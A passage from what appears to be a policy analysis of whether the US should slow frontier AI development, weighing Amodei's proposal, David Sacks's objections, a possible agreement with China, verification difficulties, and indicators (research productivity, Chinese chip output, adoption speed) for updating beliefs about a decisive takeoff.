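|---|---|---|---|
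| None | Month 18 | Month 27 | None |
| 6 months | Month 24 | Month 27 | 18% |
| 12 months | Month 30 | Month 27 | 31% |
| 24 months | Month 42 | Month 27 | 47% |

The US could wait six months alone and still arrive first, but not the year or two that Amodei wants. Waiting that long would require China to slow down too, through either controls or an agreement. The table probably understates how long the US could wait, because a US delay would also leave Chinese developers who distil American models with less to copy.

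#### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He says tests and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can afford more easily than the many businesses that make small custom models. This objection is strong against rules that cover every model, but much weaker against rules that cover only the few companies at the frontier, as Amodei intends. Lawmakers would still have to decide how to treat a small company that adapts a very capable open model. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which users can download and strip of their safeguards.

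Sacks also thinks the companies could slow down without any help. In September, he told them that if they don't want to build superintelligence, they can simply agree among themselves not to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused them of wanting to suspend competition law to form a cartel, and of seeking an approval process that would replace liability for harmful products.

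His point about liability doesn't apply to the November proposal, in which Amodei says that following the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. His advice to act voluntarily is good but limited. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example of voluntary action, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Fudan University notes that Anthropic has used this argument against pausing by itself. An agreement between competitors would solve that problem, but it might break competition law, so the companies want the government involved.

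Anthropic's commercial interest is still a reason for caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A law that delayed everyone equally could help the leading company keep its lead. That is a good reason for public officials, rather than Anthropic, to write the rules, but it doesn't make the danger less real.

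#### An agreement with China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that Beijing will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's AI development to secure a mutual slowdown. Amodei also wants to work with China on safety, but he would keep export controls in place. The two approaches conflict if Beijing demands better access to chips in return for slowing down, because Washington can't offer to relax controls it has promised to keep.

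China would find an agreement that capped both countries' AI capabilities at the same level more attractive than one that slowed both down. If both countries halved their pace, China would take 18 months instead of nine to match each American advance. Under a common ceiling, it could catch up with the US before stopping. OpenAI's founders have proposed a ceiling of this kind for AI companies, which would rise as the companies proved their safeguards. The US would lose its lead under a ceiling, but a strategist who expects a decisive takeoff might accept that if neither country could secretly exceed the limit.

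Secret projects are therefore the main difficulty. Sullivan and Feldman think a mutual restraint agreement would be fragile because the two governments distrust each other, would struggle to verify compliance, and could gain a lot by cheating. Barath Harithas of CSIS fears that the US might discover a major Chinese advance one or two years late. In a short takeoff, a head start that long could be decisive. Verification may also get harder, since American companies can monitor the chips they rent to China but not the ones China makes for itself.

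The nuclear age gives some grounds for hope. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) observes that nobody in 1945 could have predicted the test bans, inspections and limits on the spread of weapons that followed. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to these out of self-interest while remaining enemies. Drexel adds that limits on the number of weapons also let the US pursue better ones more cheaply.

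But this took a long time. The US and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963 and their first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972. Drexel himself expects more from agreements on narrower subjects, such as autonomous weapons, than from limits on theoretical future AI. The precedent is therefore much less encouraging for someone who expects a decisive takeoff by 2028 than for someone who expects decades of competition.

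US–China talks might still slow down AI, but the US can't rely on that, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The incident channel that the US announced in September keeps a larger agreement possible, and the US gives up little by having it. A unilateral pause that relied on China to follow would depend on Beijing's goodwill.

### Observations that should change a strategist's mind

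Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track how fast the frontier advances, how fast others copy it, and how Chinese investment changes. They don't say how much any of these should change before a policy does. The evidence available in late 2026 suggests some rough thresholds.

| What to watch | Latest figure | A frontier lead matters more if | A frontier lead matters less if |
|---|---|---|---|
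| Research productivity gained per point on the Epoch index | About 9%, from a survey of Anthropic engineers | Controlled tests find over 15% | Controlled tests find under 8% |
| Points that the best models gain on the index each year | About 14 for OpenAI's | The gain doubles to 28 | It stays near 14 after AI takes over most research |
| Time China takes to match Claude Mythos Preview | Forecast of 9 to 14 months | China has no match by July 2027 | China matches it before January 2027 |
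| Time ordinary firms take to reorganise around AI | Unknown; decades for electricity | Most need under 3 years | Most need over 10 years |
| Chinese chip output | Huawei forecast to make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 | China is on course for about 6% of US compute in 2030 | It is on course for 20% |

The first two rows are most useful when read together. If AI were doing most of the research at the leading companies and their models still improved by only 14 points a year, the feedback loop would be much weaker than the dominance argument requires. If progress has accelerated since the summer, as Amodei claims, the acceleration should also appear in this measure within a year or so. If it doesn't, strategists should trust such claims less, unless the companies are holding back their best models.

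If a Chinese developer matched Mythos Preview quickly by using foreign chips or distillation, that would mainly show that the US could do more to stop both.

Adoption speed affects how much a lead is worth outside the laboratory. A nine-month lead covers a quarter of a three-year reorganisation but less than 8 percent of a ten-year one. Productivity statistics and surveys of how much work firms give to AI would help to measure adoption speed. If output per hour in insurance or accounting grew by 5 percent a year for several years, adoption would be moving much faster than it did with electricity. Slow adoption wouldn't rule out a sudden advance inside a laboratory, so it should change estimates of C more than estimates of p.

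Chinese chip output also belongs on the cost-benefit side of the rule, because high output would make denial less useful even if expectations about takeoff stayed the same.

How far an observation should move p depends on how much more likely the observation is under one belief than the other. Suppose a strategist puts p at 10 percent and then sees a result that is four times as likely if a decisive takeoff is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, so p becomes about 31 percent. A result four times as likely without a decisive takeoff would instead lower p to about 3 percent. If the threshold for supporting denial is 9 percent, the strategist should support it after the first result and oppose it after the second.

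Someone who starts at 60 percent would fall to just below 9 percent only after two independent results of that strength against takeoff. Writing down the thresholds in advance is therefore worthwhile, because a confident person can usually explain away a single disappointing or unexpectedly good model after the fact.

The government doesn't yet have good access to the most important evidence. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* notes that the frontier labs hold most of the knowledge about what new models can and can't do. These companies also have a financial interest in how Washington interprets that knowledge. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access and who could measure how much AI speeds up research without relying on a company's survey of its own engineers. Those measurements would be useful whether or not Congress ever decides to slow AI development.
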